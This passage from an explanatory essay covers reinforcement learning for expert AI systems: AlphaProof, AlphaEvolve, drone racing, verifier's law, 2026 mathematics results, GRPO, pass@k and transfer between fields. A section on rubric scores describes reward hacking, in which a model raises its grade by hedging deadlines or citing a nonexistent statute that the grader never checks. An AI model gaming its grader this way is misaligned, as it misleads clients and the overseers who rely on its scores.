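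The results in other games are better evidence of maturity than the margin. Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm with almost the same settings for Go and for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and beat a leading program in each. Moving to a new board game took its rules, a way to encode the board and computing time, which is close to routine engineering. But amateurs later beat strong Go programs with unusual play, so success in self-play does not guarantee success against every opponent.

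### Proofs, programs and drones

In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) applied the loop to mathematics. Their system, AlphaProof, replaces the rules of chess with Lean, a proof assistant and formal language for mathematics. Lean's small core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows. A position is the set of facts established so far and goals still to prove. A move is a tactic, a short command that advances the proof. The network suggests tactics and estimates how hard the rest of the proof will be. Each tactic subtracts one point from the score, which favours short proofs. If a tactic splits a goal into several parts, the longest branch determines the score.

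Mathematics has no single starting position as chess does, so AlphaProof needed a supply of problems. A language model turned about one million problems written in ordinary language into about 80 million formal ones. The translations didn't have to be faithful, because a mistranslated problem is still a valid statement that the system can try to prove or disprove, and Lean checks the attempt just as exactly.

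Unlike AlphaZero, AlphaProof drew on a lot of human work. Its network first trained on some 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 steps from human-written proofs. The reinforcement learning that followed used about 80,000 chip-days. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also generates variants, such as simpler or more general versions, and trains on those before trying the original again. On past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, excluding geometry, it solved 33.2% with two chip-minutes per problem and 58.3% with 500 chip-days.

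At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three problems and a companion system solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. Only five human contestants solved one of these four problems. But experts had translated the problems into Lean by hand, AlphaProof took two to three days on each of its solutions, far longer than contestants get, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. The result was strong by the standard of the best school students, who are still some way below the best mathematicians.

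AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, searches for computer programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the loop. A user supplies a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is a program that gives any candidate a score. A language model rewrites some of the better candidates, the evaluator scores the new versions, and the best of them become the basis for the next round. The aim, in the notation of *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026), is

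p* = argmax V(p)

where p is a candidate program and V(p) its score. The collection of programs improves from round to round, while the language model can stay the same. To stop the search from settling on one idea too early, AlphaEvolve also preserves variety, for example by keeping programs of different length or complexity, as *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains. Google has used the system to schedule work in data centres, simplify circuits and find faster ways to multiply matrices.

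The loop can also produce a machine that works in the physical world. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, trained a racing drone called Swift in a simulator. At each moment t its network received the score

r = λ(dₜ₋₁ − dₜ) + r_view + r_smooth − r_crash

where d is the distance to the centre of the next gate and λ is a weight, so the drone earns points by getting closer. The other terms reward keeping the gate in the camera's view and giving smooth commands, and deduct five points for a crash, which ends the attempt. Training took 100 million simulated steps, or 50 minutes on one workstation. The team then flew the real drone for about 50 seconds, measured how its flight and its sensor readings departed from the simulation, built those differences into the simulator and trained the network further.

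Swift raced three human champions who had practised on the track for a week. It won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time by half a second. An evenly matched racer would win at least 15 of 25 about one time in five, so the races alone show only that Swift was at the champions' level. The lap times are better evidence that it was faster. Its reaction time of 40 milliseconds, compared with about 220 for expert pilots, was a considerable advantage. The pilots could carry on after a crash and cope with a change in the lighting, neither of which Swift had trained for.

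### Why checking can be easier than solving

These systems all rely on answers being easier to check than to find. If a proof takes 20 steps and there are 30 plausible choices at each, there are about 3 × 10²⁹ possible sequences, but a checker only has to go through the 20 steps of the one it is given. A system that guesses well can therefore make many wrong attempts and use the checker to identify a right one.

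The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, turns this into a general prediction. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. He names five properties that make a task suitable:

- people agree on what a good solution is
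- checking one takes seconds
- many checks can run at once
- the check tracks real quality closely
- the score ranks solutions instead of only passing or failing them

One of his examples is finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 unit hexagons. AlphaEvolve has worked on this problem, which has all five properties. He also points out that such a system doesn't have to generalise. A diagnostic network has to work on patients it has never seen, but a method for finding one good packing of hexagons only has to work for that problem.

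Preparation can make checking easier, as an answer key does for a mathematics competition and a thorough set of tests does for a programming exercise. In other fields, checking an idea is harder than proposing one. Wei notes that anyone can invent a diet in a minute, but finding out whether it helps people takes years. The table sorts fields roughly from the fastest and most exact scores to the slowest and least exact.

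| Field | What gives the score | Typical time | What a good score can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board games | the rules | almost none | nothing, within the game |
| Formal mathematics | a proof checker | seconds to minutes | whether the formal statement is the intended one |
| Algorithms, packing problems | a measuring program | seconds to hours | goals left out of the measure |
| Software | a test suite | seconds to minutes | behaviour the tests don't cover |
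| Drone racing | a simulator | faster than real time | differences between simulator and track |
| Drugs, diets | trials on people | months to years | rare or late effects |
| Legal advice, essays | human judges | minutes to days | whatever the judges overlook or dispute |

Wei's law is a rule of thumb, since nobody has measured the proportionality it claims. His evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that systems have solved nearly all of them. But as he acknowledges, benchmarks that are hard to check would struggle to become popular, so the sample favours his conclusion.

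AlphaProof's results also show that success depends on more than how easily answers can be checked. With its largest compute budget, it solved 75.7% of past Olympiad problems in number theory but 20.3% of those in combinatorics, although Lean checks both equally well. A system can't learn from a pass-or-fail score until one of its attempts succeeds, so it also needs guesses good enough to succeed occasionally, or easier versions of the problem to start on.

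### Mathematics in late 2026

Mathematics is a good test of the law because a proof checker can determine exactly whether a proof is correct, even for problems that experts have failed to solve for decades. AI systems solved competition problems first. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that two systems, AxiomProver and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent, each produced Lean proofs for all 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates, and that a third, Aristotle, reached gold-medal level at the 2025 Olympiad. A year earlier, AlphaProof had fallen just short of gold-medal level, and its makers thought most academic groups could not afford to train such a bespoke system. Several organisations can now build provers like these, which is a sign of maturity.

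Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, made FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level math problems whose answers are known but unpublished. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, high-school mathematics was still a challenge for AI systems in mid-2024, but by the end of 2025 they were solving problems that only top human experts were expected to manage. The test checks only final answers, so a high score doesn't establish that the reasoning was sound.

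An unsolved problem has no answer key, so a solution has to be judged by its proof. Quanta Magazine reports that on 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced ten mathematical advances by Astra, a model it had not yet released, including solutions to three problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems himself, said such models are "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done". OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had also tried other major problems and failed, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that OpenAI did not disclose how many, or what the failures had cost. The number of attempts matters because ten successes in 12 would show much greater reliability than ten in 1,000.

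A benchmark with a fixed list of problems and a fixed budget avoids this problem. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs the main website on Erdős problems, chose them from 652 for difficulty and interest, and included only those whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with at most $300 and 72 hours of working time, and must prove or disprove the statement in Lean. GPT-6 Astra, one of five AIs in the first evaluation, solved two conjectures (3%).

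Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October, with or without AI and on any budget. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. The earlier result of two out of 68 measures what a model does alone for a modest sum, while 17 out of 68 shows how fast the list shrinks when companies can spend as much and try as often as they like. Solving a quarter of a list of publishable open problems in about two months is remarkable progress, but the other three quarters remain unsolved even though Lean can check proofs of them perfectly well. A solved problem also does not always mean that a machine has beaten the best mathematicians, because some open problems have received far less human effort than others.

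### Checked proofs and unchecked claims

The weakest support for a claim to have proved a theorem is an announcement, or a manuscript that no expert has worked through. A Lean proof is much stronger, but it guarantees only that the formal statement follows from the accepted axioms. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what people think it means. The blogger thezvi made this point about the August results in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, adding that they looked good so far.

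Epoch AI takes several steps to close the gap. Its conjectures come from an open library of formal statements or from a translation that Bloom reviewed. A program called Comparator then compiles the trusted statement and the model's submission in isolation. It accepts the submission only if it proves the identical statement from permitted axioms and the Lean kernel confirms every step. Readers still have to trust the kernel, Comparator, the isolation and the human judgement that the statement is right.

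The most famous claim of the year concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had asked for about 90 years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. On 8 September, OpenAI published a proof that it can, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), along with a Lean version. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that around 10,000 AI agents working at once reached the solution in 88 hours, and that putting it into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours. Human mathematicians were also close to a solution, and *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* (Stan, 2026) reports that those in dispute with OpenAI had published machine-checkable proofs of their own. Two weeks after the announcement, mathematicians who spoke to NPR believed that OpenAI's proof was technically correct. The proof is therefore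 much better supported than an unchecked claim, but the dispute makes it harder to say how much the system achieved independently.

### What limits the method

Learning by trial takes many trials. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours. If each game had been a day-long laboratory experiment, 1,000 laboratories working in parallel would have needed about 120 years. In a field with slow experiments, a system has to learn from far fewer trials or run most of its trials in simulation.

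A simulation then has to be accurate enough. Kaufmann and colleagues tested three rival drone controllers with noisier sensor readings or more realistic aerodynamics than in the idealised conditions they were built for. All three had flown the track successfully before, but none could complete a lap under the new conditions. Swift coped because 50 seconds of real flight data were enough to correct its simulator. That worked for one aircraft on one track with well-understood physics. Nobody has an equally good simulator of a patient, a courtroom or a national economy, and a little extra data would not fix a bad one.

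Even a fast and exact score may measure the wrong thing. Swift's score rewarded progress towards the next gate and did not account for the opponent, although the aim was to win the race. Swift therefore flew as fast as it could even with a clear lead, when a human pilot would slow down to avoid a crash. Four of its ten defeats came from collisions with the other drone.

Writing a better score can take a lot of expert work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes specialists who used AlphaEvolve on their own problems. They spent many months discovering constraints they had not thought to state, before the score guided the system to valid solutions. So even if a new field needs no archive of human examples, it may still need experts to turn what they know about good work into a program.

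A version of the problem appears even in mathematics, which has the best verifier of any science. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) quotes Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who thinks the 166-page Navier–Stokes proof could advance the field after serious rewriting but says that "as of today, the paper doesn't teach us much". Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but mathematicians also want to understand why a theorem is true and what else follows from it, and no program yet scores how well a proof helps them do so.

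## Training a general model into an expert

AlphaZero learned each game with a new network that started from random parameters. Most developers of specialist systems now start from a language model already trained on text from nearly every field. They train it further on demonstrations of good work, improve it through reinforcement learning on its own attempts, and give it tools and extra computing time when it is used.

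### The route from general text to expert work

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (2025)*, a book on these methods, calls the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its R1 model the clearest documentation of the training recipe. DeepSeek's later model V4 followed a similar path. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that pre-training used more than 32 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific papers. This stage produces a base model, which contains a great deal of knowledge but only continues text, so it may well reply to a question with a list of further questions.

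The next stage uses demonstrations, which are tasks with complete worked answers. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), this short stage fixes the format of answers and tool requests, and starts some habits of reasoning that reinforcement learning then develops. Models can also produce the demonstrations. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), a larger model attempted 5,000 trip-planning tasks, and the researchers kept the 1,198 attempts that succeeded and followed the format exactly. Small models learned to plan trips by training on those attempts, then practising on about 1,000 other tasks. The largest of these small models needed 16 graphics processors, which many university groups could afford.

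DeepSeek also trained a model without demonstrations. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes this model, R1-Zero, which went straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning. A program gave it points only for correct final answers, code that passed its tests and use of the right format. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question. That makes about 5.3 million attempts, compared with AlphaZero's 44 million games of chess. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The answers became much longer, and the model increasingly went back over its own steps, although it earned no points for doing so.

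R1-Zero was hard to read, however. It mixed English and Chinese in one argument, and it did poorly at writing and open-ended questions. For R1 itself, DeepSeek therefore alternated between the two kinds of training:

1. The model trained on a first set of demonstrations. *DeepSeek-R1* puts their number in the thousands, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* at more than 100,000.
2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems followed, with a small reward for keeping to one language. The reward made the answers easier to read and slightly less accurate.
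3. DeepSeek sampled answers from the improved model, kept the good ones and trained on about 800,000 examples, three quarters of them reasoning problems.
4. A second round of reinforcement learning mixed reasoning problems with general requests.

Further gains come at the time of use, without changing the parameters. R1-Zero's score rose from 77.9% to 86.7% when it answered each question repeatedly and only the most common answer counted. V4 has three effort settings, and in DeepSeek's tests the lowest allowed 8,000 tokens and the highest 384,000. For formal proofs, V4 can call the Lean proof assistant and a search engine for tactics up to 500 times. In a version that uses more computation, it first writes solutions in ordinary language, discards those that fail its own checks and uses the rest to guide the formal proof.

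Much of this has become routine. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the model's demonstration stage and its first, broad stage of reinforcement learning as following established recipes, but omits the data used. That fits the idea that the method is mature and that data now distinguishes developers. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the recipe also depends on a usable score.

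### One update with eight attempts

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, is the most common way to turn scores into changes to a language model. An older method trains a second network to estimate how well an attempt ought to do. GRPO makes do without one by comparing several attempts at the same problem. If attempt i gets the reward rᵢ, its advantage is

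Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where the mean and the standard deviation cover all the attempts in the group. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a maths problem and three are correct. The correct ones get a reward of 1 and the others 0. The mean is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625), or 0.484. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 = +1.29, and each wrong one (0 − 0.375) / 0.484 = −0.77. The three positive values and the five negative ones add up to zero.

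Training makes every token of the correct attempts more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these numbers. A correct solution with a pointless detour gets credit for the detour too. Over many problems such accidents should largely cancel out, since detours appear in wrong attempts as well. In simplified form, the update maximises

J = (1/G) Σᵢ min( ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ) − βD

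G is the number of attempts. The ratio ρᵢ compares the probability of attempt i under the updated model with its probability under the model that produced it, so it starts at 1. Once a correct attempt's ratio exceeds 1 + ε, making that attempt more likely no longer increases the objective, which prevents one lucky group from changing the model too much. D measures how far the model has drifted from an earlier version, and β sets the penalty for drifting.

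In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) prove that with right-or-wrong rewards, the strength of the first such update equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The table shows their result for groups of eight.

| Correct attempts | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Strength of update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
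| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 | 0.48 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and nothing in the model changes. One of the eight may have been a single slip away from the answer, but the scores don't distinguish it from nonsense. A group in which every attempt succeeds is equally uninformative. For a problem that the model solves with probability p, the chance that a group of G attempts gives no signal is

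pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, the chance that a group of attempts gives no signal is 66% for groups of eight and 4% for groups of 64. If it never solves the problem, the chance is 100% for groups of any size. Bay and Yearick applied the formula for this chance to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates for a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B. With eight attempts per problem, 44% of the problems would give no signal, and with 64 attempts, 17% still would give none. In its 64 recorded attempts at each problem, the model never solved 4.0% of the problems and always solved 7.2%.

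Some training programs discard the uninformative groups and draw new problems, which makes better use of each update but teaches the model nothing about the problems it never solves. The model needs demonstrations, partial credit or, as with AlphaProof, easier versions of those problems to start on. Self-play largely avoids this difficulty, because one of two beginners wins any game that isn't a draw. Random text almost never solves a legal problem, so a language model has to be fairly good at law before reinforcement learning can improve it.

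### How tests and rubrics become scores

Programmers write tests to check their own software, and these tests can also grade a model's work. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an industry newsletter, explain how SWE-rebench turns them into tasks. Its makers started with 450,000 changes that programmers had proposed to public projects. A program ran each project's tests before and after the human fix. It kept a task only if at least one test failed before the fix, every failing test passed afterwards, and the tests that had already passed still did. That left 21,336 tasks on which a program can score a model's fix in the same way. DeepSeek trained an earlier model, V3.2, on 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub, the main site for sharing code.

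Few professions keep anything like a test suite. For medicine, law or finance, AI companies hire practitioners to design tasks, write model solutions and draw up rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a good answer should meet. Another model then reads each attempt and decides which criteria it meets. A simple score is

R = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where cⱼ is 1 if the attempt meets criterion j and 0 otherwise, and wⱼ is the weight of that criterion.

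Suppose a lawyer writes a rubric for a letter advising a tenant on how to end a lease. It gives four points for finding the relevant clause, three for the right deadline, and one each for citing the statute, mentioning the deposit and using plain language. A letter that gets only the deadline wrong scores 0.7. It is useless to the tenant, who will miss the date, but if the other letters in its group average 0.5, its advantage is positive and GRPO makes letters like it more likely. After thousands of updates, the model may also have learned to raise its score by, for example, listing several possible deadlines or citing a nonexistent statute that the grader never looks up. Researchers call this reward hacking, where the model's score rises while its work stays the same or gets worse.

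*DeepSeek-R1* reports that learned graders are susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training, so DeepSeek used only fixed rules to score reasoning. There was no fixed rule for helpfulness, so DeepSeek trained a grader on 66,000 pairs of answers. An existing model had judged each pair four times with the order shuffled, and DeepSeek balanced the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers so that the grader wouldn't simply favour longer ones. DeepSeek used these preference scores only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. By contrast, R1-Zero had trained against exact checks for 10,400 steps. On this evidence, a learned grader was good enough for refining a model late in training but couldn't support the much longer training that an exact score allows.

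By 2026 DeepSeek had changed its method. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a model that grades its own attempts using rubrics and learns to grade better through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek says this gives highly robust scores with few human annotations. That would be a considerable advance for fields where answers can't be checked exactly, but it is the developer's own assessment. Because the same parameters produce and grade the answers, the model may also overlook its own mistakes.

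An exact check on the final answer does not test the reasoning behind it. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tests a model's written reasoning by cutting it off at successively earlier points to see whether the model's answer changes, and by giving it to a second model, which has to tell which answer it leads to. The paper concludes that rewarding correct answers is not enough to make the reasoning pass such tests. This may not matter in a mathematics contest, but a judge or a patient usually needs reasons as well as an answer.

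### New skill or better use of old skill

Reinforcement learning clearly raises scores, but researchers disagree about whether it teaches a language model anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with trained versions of the same models on a measure called pass@k. A problem counts as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p,

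pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Allowing many attempts can therefore change which of two models scores higher. Suppose a base model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 2% of the time, and that after training it solves A 90% of the time and B never. The average success rate for one attempt rises from 16% to 45%, but with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost always solves both, while the trained model solves only A.

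Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures, in models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and maths problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at pass@128. In a single training run, first-attempt accuracy rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers read the base model's solutions to the hardest grade-school problems it had solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems.

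They concluded that training makes good solutions more frequent without adding new ones, and can even lose some. A year earlier, *DeepSeekMath* had similarly reported that reinforcement learning improved the majority answer but not pass@k. In Yue and colleagues' tests, training a small model on worked solutions from a stronger one did extend the range of problems it could solve. Developers can use this method to catch up with the leader, but it can't explain how the leader got ahead.

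The training runs in these experiments were small compared with those at the leading companies. One of the programming models trained for 832 steps, less than a tenth of R1-Zero's run, though steps in different runs are only roughly comparable. Raising the number of attempts per problem during training from 8 to 32 improved pass@k slightly. Yue and colleagues left open whether a model would eventually surpass its base model with much more training.

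Research in 2026 has not ended the dispute. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives? (2026)* reports that some researchers find pass@k stagnates or falls after training, while others find it rises substantially. It supports the second view and proposes that training on sub-tasks the model can already solve makes long chains of them possible. To illustrate how large the effect could be, suppose a problem takes 40 independent steps and a model gets each right 70% of the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 1.6 million attempts. If training raises its accuracy to 95% per step, without teaching it any new kind of step, it solves the problem 13% of the time.

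*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs (2026)* attributes the limit to the fact that the problems that most require new reasoning never produce a reward. Its title claims that a curriculum, which builds up to hard problems through easier ones, can get past the limit. If so, both camps may be describing their own experiments correctly. Ordinary training on a fixed set of problems mostly sharpens what the model can already do, while training that keeps supplying problems at the edge of its ability can extend that ability.

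Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities or only sharpens existing ones matters more in some fields than in others. A base model that finds a correct proof once in 256 attempts is useful if Lean can identify it, but 256 letters of advice with one right among them are useless to a client who can't tell which it is. In law or medicine, getting it right the first time is a large part of expertise, so training would be valuable even if Yue and colleagues were entirely correct. Sharpening alone is a weaker explanation for performance beyond the best practitioners, because the base model learned mainly from what people had written. The open mathematical problems that AI systems solved in 2026 suggest that the whole process can reach answers nobody had recorded. They don't show how much reinforcement learning contributed, since tools and a very large number of attempts may have mattered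 as much.

### Does training in one field help in another?

Mathematics and programming have the best verifiers, so it would be very useful if training a model in them also made it better at law and medicine. *DeepSeekMath* reports two controlled experiments on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Both continued the model's pre-training on new text, so they test transfer in general rather than transfer from reinforcement learning.

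The first experiment tested whether training on code helps a model with mathematics. One copy of the model trained on 400 billion tokens of code and then 150 billion tokens of mathematics, while a control copy trained on general text instead of code before the mathematics. The copy trained on code solved 21.9% of a set of grade-school word problems and 15.3% of a harder set, compared with 19.1% and 14.4% for the control. A third copy, trained on the mathematics alone, solved 20.5% and 13.1%. Compared with this third copy, training on code first added only 1.4 points on the first set and 2.2 on the second, whereas the mathematics training alone had raised the first score from 2.9% to 20.5%.

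In the second experiment, the researchers tested such copies outside mathematics, using MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), BBH (varied reasoning tasks) and short programming exercises.

| Further training | MMLU | BBH | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 28.1% | 12.2% |
| Mathematics | 32.3% | 32.5% | 11.6% |
| Code | 25.0% | 31.5% | 25.0% |
| Code, then mathematics | 36.2% | 35.3% | 12.2% |
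| Code and mathematics mixed | 33.5% | 35.6% | 29.3% |

MMLU questions have four options, so the original model was guessing, and training on mathematics raised its score somewhat above chance. Some of the 57 subjects are mathematical or scientific, so part of the gain isn't transfer to a distant field. The programming column shows that the model lost everything it had gained from code when it was then trained on mathematics, and kept those gains only when the two were mixed. A model this small may not have had the capacity for both, and larger ones could behave differently.

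The evidence from reinforcement learning is less controlled. DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 questions from two English maths collections, and the model's scores rose on every other benchmark in the study, including the Chinese ones. However, those benchmarks also tested maths. R1-Zero, which was trained on mathematics, programming and logic, did well on graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, but not at writing. Skill seems to carry over best to tasks of the same form, where a long derivation ends in one checkable answer.

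The way developers train models also suggests that transfer between fields is limited. *Replay, Don't Resample (2026)* notes that reinforcement learning on several fields at once causes interference between them, so leading developers often train separate experts and combine them afterwards. DeepSeek merged more than ten experts into V4, and the makers of Solar Open 2 trained twelve, including one for coding and one for office work. Developers would have little reason to train an office-work expert if practice in mathematics made a model good at office work.

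### Choosing the people to compare with

DeepSeek compares R1-Zero's AIME score with the average human entrant's, and R1-Zero's is much higher. The entrants are school students, and the best of them score well above that average.

In programming, contests offer a stronger baseline. To rate V4, DeepSeek took 114 problems from 14 contests in the top division of Codeforces, a site where programmers compete for a rating. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and DeepSeek drew ten at random as a sequence of submissions. For each problem solved, the model received the median score of the people who had solved it after the same number of failed attempts. Its total determined its place among the human entrants, and so its rating. This compares the model with serious competitors on identical problems, but it doesn't penalize the model for working slowly, as the contests do human entrants.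 Contest problems are also short and exactly specified, unlike most of a programmer's work. In a test of job-like tasks in 44 occupations, Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 tied or beat experienced professionals in 71% of comparisons. Those professionals are a tougher baseline than average workers but are not the best in their fields.

Forecasts can be scored exactly, but only once the outcome is known. A common measure is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the predicted probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% for something that happens scores 0.04, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. Questions about the past give quick feedback, but their answers may be in the model's pre-training data, so a fair test has to use future events. Averaging a crowd's forecasts cancels out many individual errors,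 so the average usually beats a typical member of the crowd. A system that beats individual amateurs may still lose to that average, or to a team of forecasters with a long record of success.

Researchers can score persuasion by how much people change their stated opinions after a conversation, compared with a control group. This is slower than running a test suite because it needs human participants, and it scores a false argument as highly as a true one if both change opinions equally. For a fair comparison, the human persuader needs the same topic, as much preparation and a reason to try hard. A model that writes pages of relevant facts in seconds would easily outdo a volunteer typing for a small fee, but showing that it can beat the best campaigners or negotiators would take a separate test.

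## One general model or many narrow ones

AlphaFold and GraphCast each do one job, while language models trained on medicine, law and programming do many. Superhuman specialists could be separate systems for each field or one general model that companies adapt to field after field. The difference matters for maturity because much of the work for each new field would already be done if one model could serve every field, while separate networks would share little more than a method.

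### The case for separate systems

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) set out the best-known picture of a world of separate systems, which he called Comprehensive AI Services. AI would consist of many services, such as translation or engineering design, each performing a bounded task, possibly far better than people do. No single system would have to be good at everything, because one of the services would build new systems as new tasks came up. AI can increasingly perform the tasks that make up AI research, so Drexler expected the whole collection to improve faster and faster without any one program rewriting itself.

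Drexler wanted to limit each system's tasks but not its knowledge. In his example, a translation service works better with extensive knowledge of the world but still only translates. His approach therefore allows a narrow service to use a very broadly trained language model, although he was writing before such models were of much use.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) make a more direct case for specialisation in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, co-wrote the paper. They start from the claim that human intelligence isn't general either. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player in history, is bad at chess by the standard of an ordinary computer program. They argue that people seem general to themselves because they can't see the tasks they are unable to learn.

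Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. He argued that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory, so what a brain could do with them tells us little about its actual abilities. Both sides can be right, since Hassabis is describing an idealised learner and Goldfeder and colleagues are describing a real one.

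Goldfeder and colleagues propose an alternative goal, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence: AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills. This is close to asking how mature the technology is, because both concern the effort needed to master the next field. But the definition doesn't settle whether the result should be one system or many, since a general model that learned tax law in a week would do well on their measure.

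### What the no free lunch theorem proves

Goldfeder and colleagues rest part of their case on the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It states that no learning or optimisation method is best for every problem. For prediction, one can write it as

Σ_f err(A, f) = Σ_f err(B, f)

where A and B are any two learning methods, f runs over every possible rule connecting inputs to answers, and err is the error on cases the learner hasn't seen. If every rule is equally likely, all methods do equally well on average.

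Suppose, for example, that a disease depends on three symptoms, each present or absent, which makes eight possible combinations. A clinic has records for five of them, and a learner has to predict the other three. Each of those three could mean sick or healthy, so there are 2³ = 8 possible sets of answers. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets all three right under one of these sets, two right under three, one right under three, and none right under one. Across the eight sets, it averages 1.5 correct out of 3, whether it extends the pattern in the records or predicts the opposite.

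The result is correct, but it depends on counting every completion equally. Almost all possible rules are patternless lists of answers, so studying past patients would not help a doctor diagnose the next one. Real diseases have causes, and patients with similar symptoms tend to have similar conditions, so a learner that assumes some regularity can do well on all of these diseases at once.

The theorem doesn't favour narrow systems over broad ones either. Averaged over every imaginable relation between protein sequences and shapes, AlphaFold would do no better than guessing. It succeeds because its design and training fit the proteins that exist. Goldfeder and colleagues are right to use the theorem against definitions of AGI that cover everything computable, and to conclude that good performance requires assumptions about the problem. But the theorem doesn't determine how broad those assumptions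 can be. The assumption that the next word depends on the meaning of the previous ones, for example, has proved useful in law, medicine and programming.

### Limited resources and conflicting tasks

Their argument from finite resources doesn't depend on the theorem. A developer who divides a budget B equally among n unrelated tasks spends B/n on each, which approaches zero as n grows. A rival who spends all of B on one of those tasks should do better at it. The same logic applies to organisms and companies, which tend to specialise when they compete for limited resources.

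The arithmetic assumes that the tasks have nothing in common and that both developers have the same budget. Legal advice, diagnosis and accounting all require reading, following instructions, keeping track of facts and drawing conclusions, so money spent on those skills helps with all three. The developer of a general model also usually has more money, because customers in every field help pay for the model.

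Tasks can also interfere with one another inside a network, an effect called negative transfer. Training moves the parameters against the gradient, the list of numbers that gives the direction in which the error rises fastest. If two tasks with gradients g₁ and g₂ share their parameters, a small step of size η on both changes the error on task 1 by approximately

ΔL₁ ≈ −η(‖g₁‖² + g₁·g₂)

Suppose g₁ is (3, 1), so that ‖g₁‖² is 10. If g₂ is (2, 1), the product g₁·g₂ is 7, and task 1 improves by 17η instead of the 10η it would gain alone. If g₂ is (−4, 1), the product is −11, and task 1 gets worse by η. Training on one task can therefore help or harm another, depending on how much structure they share. The harm occurred in the small DeepSeek model, which lost its programming gains when it was later trained on mathematics.

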